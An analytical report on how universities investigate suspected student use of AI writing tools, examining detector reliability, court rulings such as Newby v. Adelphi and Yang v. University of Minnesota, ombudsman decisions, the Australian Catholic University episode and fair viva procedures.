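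Such losses are a reason to act on weaker evidence if the action is mild. *A brief update*, by Mills, recommends roughly this. Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, opposed detectors for two years. Then a student kept submitting work that was clearly not his own, along with a document history that showed him typing it. He admitted to using AI only after he realised that an appeal would involve a detector. Mills now uses Turnitin's detector as one indicator among several and treats a flag as a reason to look at the student's process and perhaps arrange a meeting. A student who can discuss the essay, shows how they wrote it and denies using AI gets the benefit of the doubt, while one who can't discuss it has to rewrite it.

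In the autumn of 2025, Turnitin flagged significantly more of Mills's students. Mills met many of them, and often apologised and agreed that the flag was wrong. Some of those students may have persuaded Mills that a correct flag was wrong, so the meetings don't give an error rate. They do show that even a mild response takes time and causes stress. Mills wondered whether Turnitin had changed its software. If it had, any likelihood ratio based on the older version would have been out of date.

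The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* says that the university has to prove its case, and that an academic's instincts and a detector's score are not, on their own, credible evidence on the balance of probabilities. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), which deals with academic publishing, proposes that a report give the estimated probability of a violation, the assumed base rate and any missing evidence, instead of "AI detected". Its example is a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting, with a warning that the method is poorly calibrated for short reviews. A panel that received such a report would know that the evidence did not meet the balance of probabilities.

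But a probability over 50% can't be enough by itself, because a group's base rate can sometimes exceed 50% on its own. In the 2025 admissions data, GPTZero flagged most of the international applicants but fewer than half of the domestic ones. If the flags are right, a panel could conclude, without reading the application, that any given international applicant had probably used AI. Few people would think it fair to reject an applicant for that reason. Even using the two groups' rates as starting points would make the same flag count for more against an international student. A panel can avoid this by giving every student the same starting probability and requiring evidence about the particular essay. This will make its predictions less accurate, but AI use by others in an honest student's group won't count against that student.

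## What have courts, ombudsmen and appeal panels decided when the evidence was style?

A misconduct panel decides whether a student probably cheated, but a court reviewing that decision usually considers only whether the university followed its own rules and had a reasonable basis for its finding. A student can therefore win in court without anyone establishing who wrote the essay, or lose even though the judges might have voted differently on the panel. Two American courts ruled on such cases within five days of each other in early 2026. One ruled for a student whose essay had scored 100% on an AI detector, and the other ruled against a student whose panel had not relied on a detector.

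### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University, a private university on Long Island, in August 2024. He joined Bridges, Adelphi's support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. In November he submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam for a first-year history course, after working on it with a Bridges tutor. The professor, who knew that Newby was in the programme, gave the essay zero and reported him for using generative AI.

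The Long Island newspaper Newsday reported the professor's reasons from the court papers. Turnitin's detector had scored the essay 100% AI, the highest score the professor had ever seen, though he wrote that he did not treat it as conclusive on its own. He thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, and gave "apostolic journeys" as an example of a phrase such a student wouldn't use. The essay also strayed from the course's focus, left out required details and referred to works he had not assigned. In his report he wrote that the essay lacked "the voice that I associate with Orion (or with any college student)".

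The professor therefore made all three of the usual inferences: that the essay read like a machine's work, that it didn't sound like Newby, and that it was better than a beginner could write. But a tutor could explain much of this. Newby's mother told Newsday that he learns by going over his essays sentence by sentence and asking how to improve each one. An essay written that way should sound more advanced than one the student wrote alone. The unassigned works and missing details are evidence about content rather than style, but they fit a student who wandered off the subject about as well as one who used a chatbot.

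The two sides also disagreed about what Newby had admitted. The professor reported that Newby denied using AI when asked, but said he had used Grammarly. Newby says he mentioned that his tutors had helped him with grammar, and never said he had used Grammarly.

### Why the court annulled the finding

Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible on 3 December 2024 and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to consider the file and reach its own decision, but the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected a second time. He advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and had not written the essay with AI. Newby asked for an appeal. The same officer refused it two days later, saying that a group of faculty had reviewed the professor's evidence and found it good enough.

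In New York, a student can ask a court to annul a university's decision if the university acted arbitrarily or did not substantially follow its own rules. Newby did so in July 2025. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber of the Supreme Court for Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record.

Marber thought the professor's email weakened the accusation so much that the finding based on it had no valid basis. She also faulted Adelphi's procedure. The university's code of conduct allows accused students an adviser of their choice, but Newby had not had one. The code also promises a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision on the balance of probabilities. But the integrity officer had not considered results that Newby's parents got from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and one made by Grammarly,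 which both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The same officer had decided both the case and the appeal, which Marber thought made the right to appeal meaningless.

The email is the weakest of these reasons. The professor told Newby how to contest the finding and was plainly uneasy about how Adelphi had reached it, but he didn't write that he had changed his mind about the essay. Newby's lawyers called the email a disavowal. Marber was more cautious, saying that "at a minimum" it undermined the claim.

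The procedural reasons are stronger, but they depend on Adelphi's own documents. The right to an adviser comes from Adelphi's general code of conduct, and Adelphi argued that only its separate code of academic integrity applied. Marber rejected the argument because the general code makes no exception for plagiarism cases. If another university's rules made that exception, a student in Newby's position might have no right to an adviser.

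### What the Newby ruling left undecided

Marber criticised the officer for ignoring the two scores of 0%, but she did not find that those scores were right. An official who considers a score of 100% from one detector should also consider scores of 0% from two others, even if those two turn out to be poor detectors. Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI or whether Turnitin's detector works. She ruled without requiring Adelphi to file a full answer, because the papers already contained the facts she needed.

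Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the judge had found the allegations "completely false". Those were Newby's words, and Newsday, which Plagiarism Today cites, attributes them to him. In its advice to universities, the law firm Steptoe more accurately describes the case as a ruling about Adelphi's failure to consider Newby's evidence and give him a fair process.

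After the ruling, Adelphi said it was evaluating the decision. There seem to be no reports of an appeal. Newby's lawyer, Mark Lesko, called the case a "bellwether". The ruling may well persuade universities to change their procedures, but it doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial court.

### Yang v. University of Minnesota

In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took the written exam that students must pass before starting a dissertation. He already had a doctorate in economics from Utah State University. He had eight hours to write three essays, and took the exam remotely while travelling to Morocco, according to TechSpot. The rules allowed notes and books but no AI.

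According to the law firm LCW's summary, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the graders found that Yang's answers seemed inconsistent with his earlier writing and contained ideas that the course had not covered. They compared the answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing, with exact matches in several places. They also concluded that he had probably used ChatGPT to draft answers to practice questions.

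Yang denied all this in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing, where an advocate represented him. The five-member panel of staff and students voted unanimously that he had probably used AI, and expelled him. According to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, the panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and did not rely on detector evidence. It also held his irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony against him.

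Two courts have since ruled for the university. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed Yang's claim that the process had violated his constitutional rights. To succeed on the main part of that claim, he had to show that officials acted in bad faith or departed substantially from accepted academic norms. LCW quotes the judge as saying courts should step in only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. On 2 February 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion itself. It asked whether the finding was supported by substantial evidence, roughly enough for a reasonable panel to reach it.

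Under this test, even if the graders had only a modest ability to recognise AI prose, the court would not replace the panel's view of them with its own, provided that the panel had heard them, heard Yang's objections and given reasons. Nobody appears to have tested these graders on texts of known origin, and readers differ enormously in this skill. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a university can defend such a finding in court, but weak evidence that graders recognise AI writing reliably.

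Brown reported in February 2026 that some of Yang's other lawsuits were still open. He may also be able to refile some of the federal case. LCW says the judge dismissed it without prejudice and found his complaints about procedure premature because he had not yet exhausted his remedies under Minnesota law. But Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed with prejudice his claim that the decision against him was irrational or improperly motivated, which would prevent him from bringing that claim again.

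### Why Newby won and Yang lost

The quality of the style evidence explains only part of the difference. In both cases, the accusers thought the writing was unlike the student's own and pointed to content that didn't belong to the course. The Minnesota graders also had passages that matched ChatGPT's output word for word, but Newby's professor did not. Such matches are closer to ordinary plagiarism evidence than a remark about voice is.

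But the universities' procedures differed far more. Yang had an advocate, a hearing at which he could question witnesses, and an appeal to a vice provost who had not sat on the panel. Newby had a meeting with his accuser, a written objection, and an appeal to the official who had ruled against him. If Adelphi had held a hearing like Minnesota's and considered the parents' detector results, Newby would have lost most of his grounds for challenging the decision, even though his essay and its Turnitin score would have been the same.

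Yang complained that the hearing's chair interrupted him, limited his questions and admitted unreliable material, including an AI-probability score and an allegation the university had already dismissed. He also said the university did not give him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence until the end. The appeal court answered that he had known about the AI evidence and the charges for months. It found no breach of the university's procedures.

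### Using a chatbot's answer as the comparison

The Minnesota graders put the exam questions into ChatGPT and compared its answers with Yang's. This was a reasonable start, since a cheating student would probably paste in the questions. But ChatGPT and an honest candidate may give similar answers because they are answering the same question about the same standard methods. The useful test also compares ChatGPT's answers with those of candidates nobody suspected, to see whether Yang's were closer. Coincidence would be an unlikely explanation for long identical passages but a much more plausible one for shared examples, especially textbook ones.

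ChatGPT's answers vary, so an investigator who keeps generating them has more chances of finding a match. During the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new answers to challenge the graders' evidence. The chair stopped this, saying that the committee "does not create new evidence" at hearings. That rule is sensible for keeping hearings orderly, but somebody should have generated more answers beforehand, because the variation between them affects how strongly a match suggests cheating.

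A student suing the University of Michigan alleges a more serious flaw in a comparison of this kind. According to her complaint, the instructor gave an AI tool her own outline and his feedback on her work, had it write a text, and treated the similarity between that text and her essay as proof. If he did, the similarity was very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio (see the previous section) close to 1. Both texts came from her outline, so they would share a thesis, an order of points and probably many terms whether or not she had cheated.

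### The Michigan lawsuit

The student, known in the case as Jane Doe, sued the University of Michigan in federal court in February 2026. GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*, which reprints a Detroit News report, gives the fullest account. Doe has OCD and an anxiety disorder. She took an introductory course on great books in the autumn of 2025, and the university approved adjustments for her disabilities that September. Her instructor then accused her of using AI three times. On 10 December, a university office found that she had committed misconduct.

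The lawsuit's claims about how the university reached that decision are Doe's allegations. She says the accusations rested largely on subjective judgements of her style. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Independent, her clinicians had warned that people could misread her formal tone, meticulous structure and consistent style as artificial. The instructor allegedly called the style of one paper "unmistakable" and said he had been "immediately suspicious". The complaint also cites a public post in which he wrote that grading had made him "paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere". The post suggests he knew his suspicions might be unreliable, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about Doe.

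The medical explanation is plausible but unmeasured. Doe can show that the evidence was weak even if the explanation isn't true of people with OCD in general, because many careful students write formally and organise their essays well. She also argues that disability law required the university to adapt its procedure, because her disabilities make it hard for her to defend herself aloud under hostile questioning, and people could mistake her distress for dishonesty.

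El-Yaouti (2026), in *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*, reported on 24 February that the university had not publicly responded to the suit. The university had told the Detroit News that it doesn't comment on pending litigation. El-Yaouti also reports that the US Department of Education dismissed Doe's civil rights complaint a month after she made it. The dismissal doesn't settle the lawsuit. El-Yaouti dates the course and the complaint a year earlier than the other two reports do, which seems to be an error.

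### The ombudsman's six cases

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) once their university has rejected their appeal. In July 2025 the OIA published six anonymous case summaries, each headed *AI and academic misconduct*. It rules each complaint "Justified", "Partly Justified" or "Not Justified". Three of the summaries mention a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work.

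| Student | Evidence | OIA's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student, essay | AI detector, comparison with earlier work | Justified | The panel had not shared some of its evidence or properly considered the student's notes and plans |
| International student, coursework | Turnitin, viva | Justified | The student saw no evidence before the viva and had no chance to explain how they wrote the work |
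| International student, module assignment | Turnitin, viva | Partly Justified | Nothing showed why the panel concluded that the student had misused AI; a separate finding of collusion was reasonable |
| Postgraduate, essay | Turnitin, false references | Settled | The institution had not explained why it rejected the student's drafts and sources |
| Student, dissertation | The student's statement in a viva | Not Justified | The student said they had used AI without declaring it, and the process was fair |
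| MBA student, complaint about feedback | A detector the student ran on the feedback | Not Justified | The institution could reasonably trust the marker's account over the detector |

In the first case, which is the closest to the subject here, the panel compared the autistic student's essay with examples of their earlier work, as official guidance recommends. But it did not show the student everything it had relied on, so they could not point out, for example, that an earlier essay was in a different genre or written before a change in support. The student also said that the same software had flagged another of their essays, and that the institution had then agreed they hadn't used AI. One earlier mistake is a good reason to suspect that the software might misjudge the same writer again, though it does not prove bias. The institution reconsidered the case and decided that there had been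 no misconduct.

Both international students got into trouble over help with their English. According to the OIA's summary of the coursework case, the student had used Grammarly and believed this was allowed because English was not their first language. The viva took place long after submission and tested knowledge of the subject. It didn't cover how the student had written the assignment, so even a good explanation of the Grammarly use would not have come up. The institution rejected the appeal, saying only that the student had not met the grounds.

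In the other case, the panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the full transcript of the viva contained no such admission. The OIA found that the student had said they used Google to look up synonyms. Newby and his professor had a similar dispute about Grammarly, but nobody seems to have produced a transcript that could settle it. The OIA also criticised the institution for not considering whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The institution might have found a good answer in Turnitin's own test, at least for longer texts.

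The same student lost on collusion. The OIA thought it reasonable to find that an outside tutor had given more help than the proofreading policy allowed. That help may have made the essay sound unlike the student. It broke the rules, but it was not necessarily the breach that Turnitin had indicated.

In the fourth case, the evidence included false references. The student said they had recorded the details wrongly because they had used so many sources, and supplied the correct references and earlier drafts of the essay. A panel could have checked this explanation by comparing each false reference with the source the student said they meant. A wrong year or a muddled author would support the explanation, but a wholly different title would not. The OIA was concerned that the institution had not shown how it dealt with the explanation, and the institution offered to decide the case again.

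The OIA considered the finding in the dissertation case sound. The institution had considered the student's answers, draft notes and written response. Its policy explained which uses of AI were improper, and it had told the student about that policy, including in an earlier misconduct case. The student complained that they got no credit for honesty, but the OIA thought a mark of zero was proportionate.

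In the MBA case, the student made the accusation, arguing that a marker's feedback was too generic and that a detector had found AI in it. The institution replied that detectors are not conclusive and that the flagged and unflagged passages had the same tone. The OIA accepted that it could give more weight to the marker's account of how they had done the work. An accused student could fairly ask for the same treatment. However, a student facing a penalty has a stronger motive to lie than a marker answering a complaint about feedback, and the institution also had an external examiner's report to support its marker.

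In the two Justified cases, the Partly Justified case and the settlement, the student won another decision by the same institution, so the headline of Times Higher Education's report on these cases, *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, is easy to misread. The OIA's summaries give the result of that new decision only for the autistic student. The OIA cannot overrule academic judgement, so it concentrates on whether the student saw the evidence, had a chance to answer it and received reasons. The six cases also can't show how often universities get such decisions wrong, because the OIA reviews only a small number of complaints about AI and chose which to publish.

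British and American reviewers can also respond differently when an institution withholds evidence or discloses it late. The OIA upheld two complaints partly because the institution had held evidence back. The Minnesota court was satisfied that Yang had known about the AI evidence in general for months, even if part of it reached him late. The OIA can be stricter about fairness because it can recommend a fresh decision without finding that anyone acted irrationally.

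### What it cost to contest a finding

Newby's immediate penalty was one workshop, which the professor described as a three-hour course. His mother told Newsday that the family spent a six-figure sum in dollars to have the finding removed. The family thought they had no choice, because a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. The case took over a year from accusation to judgment. Newby had also asked for his tuition fees and costs back, but Marber's order awards neither, and it denies every request it doesn't specifically address. A workshop is not a mild response to weak evidence if the finding stays on the record and makes the next accusation more dangerous, even if a university regards it as one.

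Yang's expulsion ended his student immigration status, and with it his legal right to stay in the United States. He asked for more than $4 million in damages and has so far won nothing from the rulings. By the spring of 2025 he had two cases in a county court, one in federal court and one in the state appeal court. The Minnesota Daily reported that he had also complained to the state's Department of Human Rights of discrimination because of his national origin. He had filed another complaint with an administrative court about the university's handling of his data.

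Haishan Yang brought at least two of these cases without a lawyer, and the records show the difficulties he had. In *Haishan Yang v. Hannah Neprash*, a federal judge struck out his request for an urgent order, partly because he had filed only some of the six documents the local rules required (U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota, 2025). The administrative judge in *Haishan Yang vs. University of Minnesota* (2025) dismissed his complaint because a complaint about data could not overturn a disciplinary decision. She refused to refund his filing fee, but did not make him pay the university's lawyers because the university had not shown that his complaint was frivolous.

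Yang took little extra risk by contesting the accusation inside the university, because the informal settlement it offered him before the hearing was expulsion, the same penalty he received afterwards. A student offered a reduced mark or a workshop has a harder choice, since contesting the accusation may take months and accepting the offer may leave a finding on the record.

Doe's lawsuit also describes a delay in her appeal. She appealed inside the university and filed a complaint of disability discrimination. The university paused the appeal while another office reviewed the discrimination complaint, but according to her lawsuit it kept the penalties in force. Her mark for the course was "No Record", which she says prevented her from graduating. She could resubmit the essays, but the instructor who had accused her would grade them. A student in this position loses time by raising the disability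 issue, even if the complaint later succeeds.

The OIA doesn't charge students, so using it is far cheaper than a lawsuit. But a student must first go through the institution's own appeal, and usually gets a new decision rather than an acquittal. Mistakes are cheapest to correct inside the university. For example, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a final-year student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work. Bryan Drost was also cleared without going to court.

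These costs also affect which disputes become public. Newby's family could pay a lawyer, and Yang had lost so much that he was willing to sue without one. No judgment is published when an honest student with less money, or a guilty one, accepts a zero or a workshop. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often accusations based on style are right.

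## What would a fair investigation look like?

Adelphi could have avoided most of its trouble in court by letting Newby bring an adviser, considering his parents' evidence and having someone new decide his appeal. Two official documents cover most of what an institution needs to do. One is a casework note that the OIA published alongside its case summaries. The other is Awdry's (2026) *Role-specific guide to promoting academic integrity, and managing and investigating academic misconduct*, written for TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator. It sets out what markers, investigators and decision-makers should each do.

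### From the rule to the accusation

The procedure starts with a rule on AI, set before students start writing. A student told to "use AI responsibly" can't know whether Grammarly or DeepL is allowed. The OIA expects institutions to make clear which uses are acceptable, often separately for each course or module. A usable rule might let students use software to correct spelling and grammar but not to rewrite sentences, and specify whether they must declare it. It should also cover dictation and any AI tool that a disabled student has permission to use. Without such a rule, an investigator can't know what a detector's score is evidence of. As InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) points out, a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

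A marker who becomes suspicious should check before accusing anyone. Awdry lists work of a much higher standard than the student's earlier work as a sign of misconduct, and thinks even a vague feeling that something is wrong is worth following up. But a sign is only a reason to look further. A switch from American to British spelling, for example, may just mean that the student learned English in more than one place. The marker can ask a colleague to read the essay, or talk informally with the student about how they put it together.

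*Moral Lessons From the Demoralized* (Collins, 2026) describes what can happen without this step. Collins, who teaches ethics at an American university, ran every final essay in a course through Pangram. Students whose essays scored 60% or more received a neutral email offering a choice between a rewrite and a C. Several protested that they had written every word, and Collins felt terrible. Pangram rarely flags human prose, so many of these students may well have used AI, but the email offered only the same two options to any who hadn't.

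If the suspicion remains, the institution should put it in writing. The OIA wants the letter to explain what the student may have done, which rule it would break and why the institution thinks so. The student should also receive all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, and be told whether the suspicion covers the whole submission or part of it. If the suspicion is based on a change in style, the institution should identify the earlier work it used for comparison. A student can't easily answer the charge "inconsistent with your previous work", but if the letter says that three paragraphs are far more formal than an essay from October, the student can reply that the October essay was a personal reflection.

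The student then needs time to find notes, get advice and arrange any disability adjustments. Neither document sets a number of days. Guilty students get this time too, and some will use it to create false evidence. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, Kumar (2026), a university teacher, recalls a student who sent in a ChatGPT log to prove that the chatbot had only commented on a finished draft. The log showed that the conversation had started after Kumar confronted the student. This is a good reason to check the dates on whatever a student submits, but refusing students time to answer would be unfair to the honest ones.

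### Reaching a decision

The OIA places the burden of proof on the institution, so a student doesn't have to show that they didn't use AI. Both documents use the balance of probabilities, but Awdry adds that a more serious penalty requires stronger evidence. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a panel needs to be surer of its finding when a wrongful punishment would do more harm.

Next, the panel should consider innocent explanations, including ones the student hasn't thought of. The OIA asks institutions to consider whether their assumptions about AI could be biased against the writing style of a disabled student or one whose first language isn't English. The panel can list what could have changed since the baseline, such as a new tutor, different software, another genre or a year of learning English, and then ask how surprising the essay would be if one of those were the reason.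 If it wouldn't be surprising at all, the change in style has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shouldn't affect the decision.

Awdry advises keeping a student's previous misconduct from the decision-makers until they have reached a finding. This matters especially in style cases, because a student whose prose looks machine-made may already have been wrongly found to have cheated, and a panel that knew of that finding would be more likely to repeat the mistake. The student should still be able to mention an earlier accusation that turned out to be wrong, as the autistic student in the ombudsman's case did.

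A panel that finds against the student should give written reasons, including why it rejected their explanation, so that the student knows what to appeal against. The OIA also expects the panel to explain why a lighter penalty would not be enough, and considers it good practice to respond to minor or first offences by teaching the student instead of punishing them. According to Awdry, the student's intent, experience and understanding of the rules affect the penalty but not the finding. So a student who misunderstood a rule on translation software has still broken it, but may only need to redo the passage.

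The decision letter should explain how to appeal. Someone who had no part in the decision should hear the appeal, because an official reviewing their own decision has already found the evidence good enough.

### What a viva can show

The OIA says students should know before a viva that it will focus on the content of the submitted work, and should get a chance to explain how they prepared it. Questions about content test understanding, but a student who understands the argument might have had a chatbot write it up, and one who can't explain it may have copied down a lecture they never followed. Questions about preparation, such as which source the student found first or what they cut, bear more directly on authorship. But students can easily invent the answers, since usually nobody else saw them work.

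Awdry would accept a finding against a student if there is evidence-based cause to think they didn't do the work and they can't answer questions about its content and how they produced it. That is reasonable when the evidence is strong, for instance when the references don't exist. But if the only evidence is a change in style, the finding depends almost entirely on the viva, and no study seems to have measured how often vivas on disputed essays reach the right conclusion. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Some students would write their own essays, others would spend an evening studying an essay by a chatbot, and examiners would question them all without knowing who had done which.

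Until someone does this, an example with invented numbers can still show why delay matters. Suppose the chance of cheating, based on the other evidence, is already 25%.

| When the viva takes place | Cheats who can't explain the essay | Honest students who can't | Chance of cheating after a poor viva | Chance of cheating after a good viva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
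| After four months | 80% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

In this example, a student who cheated is seven times as likely as an honest student to do badly in a viva held after a week. After four months, the cheat is only twice as likely to do badly, because many honest students have forgotten what they wrote, and a student who does badly is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. Doing well is as strong a sign of innocence after four months as after a week, so a late viva can still help clear a student even though a poor result is only weak evidence of cheating.

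UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, reports that one student was formally accused four months after submitting an essay, in the middle of the next semester. The OIA says examiners should usually allow for the time that has passed. They can also let the student reread the essay and bring it along. A student who cheated could also prepare by rereading, so examiners should ask less about definitions and more about the choices made in the essay, or ask the student to apply the argument to a new example.

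### Students whom a viva disadvantages

Anxiety can have the same effect as delay. If it stopped 35% of honest students from explaining their essays even in the first week, a cheat would again be only twice as likely as an honest student to do poorly in a viva. University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study in which researchers asked 771 students whether they had ever been investigated for misconduct. The 22 who said yes completed a questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress during the investigation. The researchers compared their scores with those of more than 1,000 students who had never been investigated, and with norms for Australian adults.

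*Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (White and Curtis, 2026) states its main finding in its title. It advises universities to keep investigations short and tell students about psychological support, especially international students, who are less likely to look for it. The study was small, with 22 people reporting past feelings. It also covered every kind of misconduct and doesn't show how anxiety affected anyone's answers.

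Other students face different problems, though nobody seems to have measured these in misconduct vivas either. An autistic student may answer a vague question too literally or need longer to begin, and a panel may mistake a flat voice or lack of eye contact for evasion. A deaf student may be working through an interpreter who doesn't know the technical terms. Asking that student why they preferred one English word to another is especially unfair, because the answer has to go through a second language. Second-language students who write good English with a dictionary and a week to revise may speak it hesitantly. They may also use the wrong word for what they did, as in the ombudsman's case where a panel recorded a search for synonyms as an admission of using AI.

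Awdry says that institutions should meet access requirements before the meeting, invite every student to bring a support person, and consider adjourning if the student becomes distressed. Some further adjustments would make the viva fairer without making it useless:

- The panel sends the topics a day or two ahead but keeps the exact questions back, so the student can prepare without memorising a script.
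- One person asks the questions, one at a time, and also shows them in writing.
- A student who finds speech difficult can type the answers in the room.
- The interpreter receives the essay and a list of its technical terms in advance.
- Examiners agree beforehand what a good answer would contain, and give no credit for fluency or confidence.
- Someone records the meeting, and the student can correct the transcript.

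It helps if one of the examiners has taught the student, because a hesitant answer from someone who is always hesitant in seminars is very weak evidence of who wrote the essay.

A viva by video call is easier for some disabled students but less secure. TEQSA's *Gen AI strategies emerging practice toolkit* (November 2024) warned that AI could generate answers during live oral assessments. A student who needs to take part remotely could use a supervised room nearer home. A student who types should have a computer without internet access, and someone should check beforehand that it is offline, given what happened in JCQ's religious studies case.

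### The Australian Catholic University

The Australian Catholic University (ACU) got many of these steps wrong, according to *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), an investigation for the Australian broadcaster ABC. Internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Several students said they heard about the accusation at the end of the semester, had little time to respond, and then waited months for ACU to clear them.

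ACU's integrity officers emailed students asking for handwritten and typed notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. A search history can't rule it out, because a student could have used a chatbot on another device, and it can reveal a lot about the student's health and private life. One trainee paramedic supplied dozens of pages of evidence after a detector highlighted 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked to see the rest of the university's evidence, ACU sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

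Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for a decision. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get one. Nobody can confirm that, but withholding results can harm students before their case is decided.

ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, told the ABC that the figures were "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But the ABC's documents indicate that ACU regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had sometimes been too slow and said the university regretted the effect on some students. She also said ACU had made significant improvements and no longer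 asked for search histories.

The dismissal of a quarter of the 6,000 reported cases doesn't show that ACU wrongly accused 1,500 students. ACU disputes the total and won't say how many students it wrongly accused. It may also have dismissed some cases because it couldn't prove them, and upheld others that were mistakes. *AI in academic investigations*, by the law firm MinterEllison, comes close to the 1,500 reading by describing the dismissed quarter as students "wrongly identified".

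The two sets of figures are also inconsistent. Broadley said that AI was involved in about half of confirmed breaches. If 90% of 6,000 referrals were about AI, only 600 were about anything else, so there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Adding the 1,500 dismissals still leaves more than half of the referrals unexplained. A smaller total wouldn't fix this, because the proportions would be the same. Either the 90% is wrong too, or many cases changed category or ended with neither a breach nor a dismissal. Without knowing which, nobody can work out how often ACU's accusations were right.

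### Dropping the detector, or keeping it

Australian Catholic University told staff in *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) that it would turn off Turnitin's AI indicator from 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot. Internal documents seen by the ABC show that the university had known of problems with the tool for more than a year.

Vanderbilt had disabled the same tool in August 2023. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes that decision. It also quotes statements from Yale, whose teaching centre doesn't endorse detectors, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which decided not to offer one campus-wide. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* reports that UCLA and UC San Diego dropped AI detection in 2024, followed by Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026.

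Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis (2026) told staff in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that the university had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in one term, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. Like Vanderbilt's estimate of 750, this figure would be lower if AI had written some of the work.

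The university's hearing records show that between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached a hearing ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector result. This shows how often staff treated a score as a complete case, though some of those students may have cheated. Davis also objects that Turnitin shows its result to the instructor but not the student, so the student can't raise a possible problem before the instructor sees the result.

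Teachers still suspect students without a detector, and their accusations may be less accurate, because the best detectors wrongly flag far fewer human texts than most readers do. A university that bans detectors but lets "it doesn't sound like you" decide a case is probably relying on the weaker evidence. Davis at least avoids this by ruling that suspicion of AI use, even an expert reader's, isn't enough for a finding either.

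Other institutions still use detectors as a reason to investigate further. The University of Melbourne describes Turnitin as only one piece of evidence, though UMSU reports that tutors, advocates and students say the practice is more complicated. Individual teachers can do the same. *AI Detection and Accountability*, an Idaho Pressbooks guide for teaching staff, reports that Mills treats a detector as one input and never as proof. Meanwhile, Sharkey (2026) writes from experience in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, where students submit work, so that every essay is scanned.

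Scanning everything stops teachers from checking only the students they already distrust, but it also produces many more flags, and each one needs a proper conversation. If a department has time for 20 such conversations a term and the software produces 200 flags, staff will be tempted to send emails like Collins's instead.

### Large gains on admissions tests

Companies that run admissions tests face a similar problem when someone retakes a test and does far better. In a case that became public in 2019, the College Board, which owns the SAT, questioned the result of a Florida student whose total score had risen from 900 to 1230. The College Board said it doesn't cancel scores because of a gain alone. In its letter to the student, it cited substantial agreement between her answers and those of other test takers.

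Under that policy, a large gain can prompt a review, but the case needs other evidence. This makes sense when so many people retake a test. If only one honest student in 10,000 improved by 300 points, a million retakers would still include 100 such students. When a school suspects an essay because it is much better than the last one, it is relying on the gain alone, and it usually has no other answer sheets to compare the essay with.

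Test companies have also offered some students a supervised retest. The equivalent for an essay would be to have the student write another in the same genre under supervision, with their usual software and enough time to plan and revise. A good second essay would be strong evidence for the student, but a worse one would be only weak evidence against them, because they had weeks to work on the first without anyone watching.

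### Supervising the work instead

If a student writes an essay under proper supervision, nobody needs to guess who wrote it. The University of Sydney divides assessments into two "lanes", one secured against unauthorised AI use and the other open to AI. Danny Liu, who helped develop the system, told Bergin that the aim is to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating".

But an in-class assessment isn't secure if nobody is watching the students. One student told Kumar that during an assessment in a large lecture hall, he saw from the back row that many classmates were consulting ChatGPT on their phones. This is a second-hand account of one class.

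Coursework is more accessible than exams for many disabled students. They can write on days when pain or fatigue is manageable, with software they have spent years setting up. In an exam, they have to do the same work in a fixed couple of hours. Extra time helps a slow writer but may exhaust someone with chronic fatigue. A student who dictates needs a separate room, and a locked-down exam computer may not run their software. Students without a formal diagnosis often get no adjustments. Second-language writers lose the chance to look up a word or return to a clumsy paragraph the next day.

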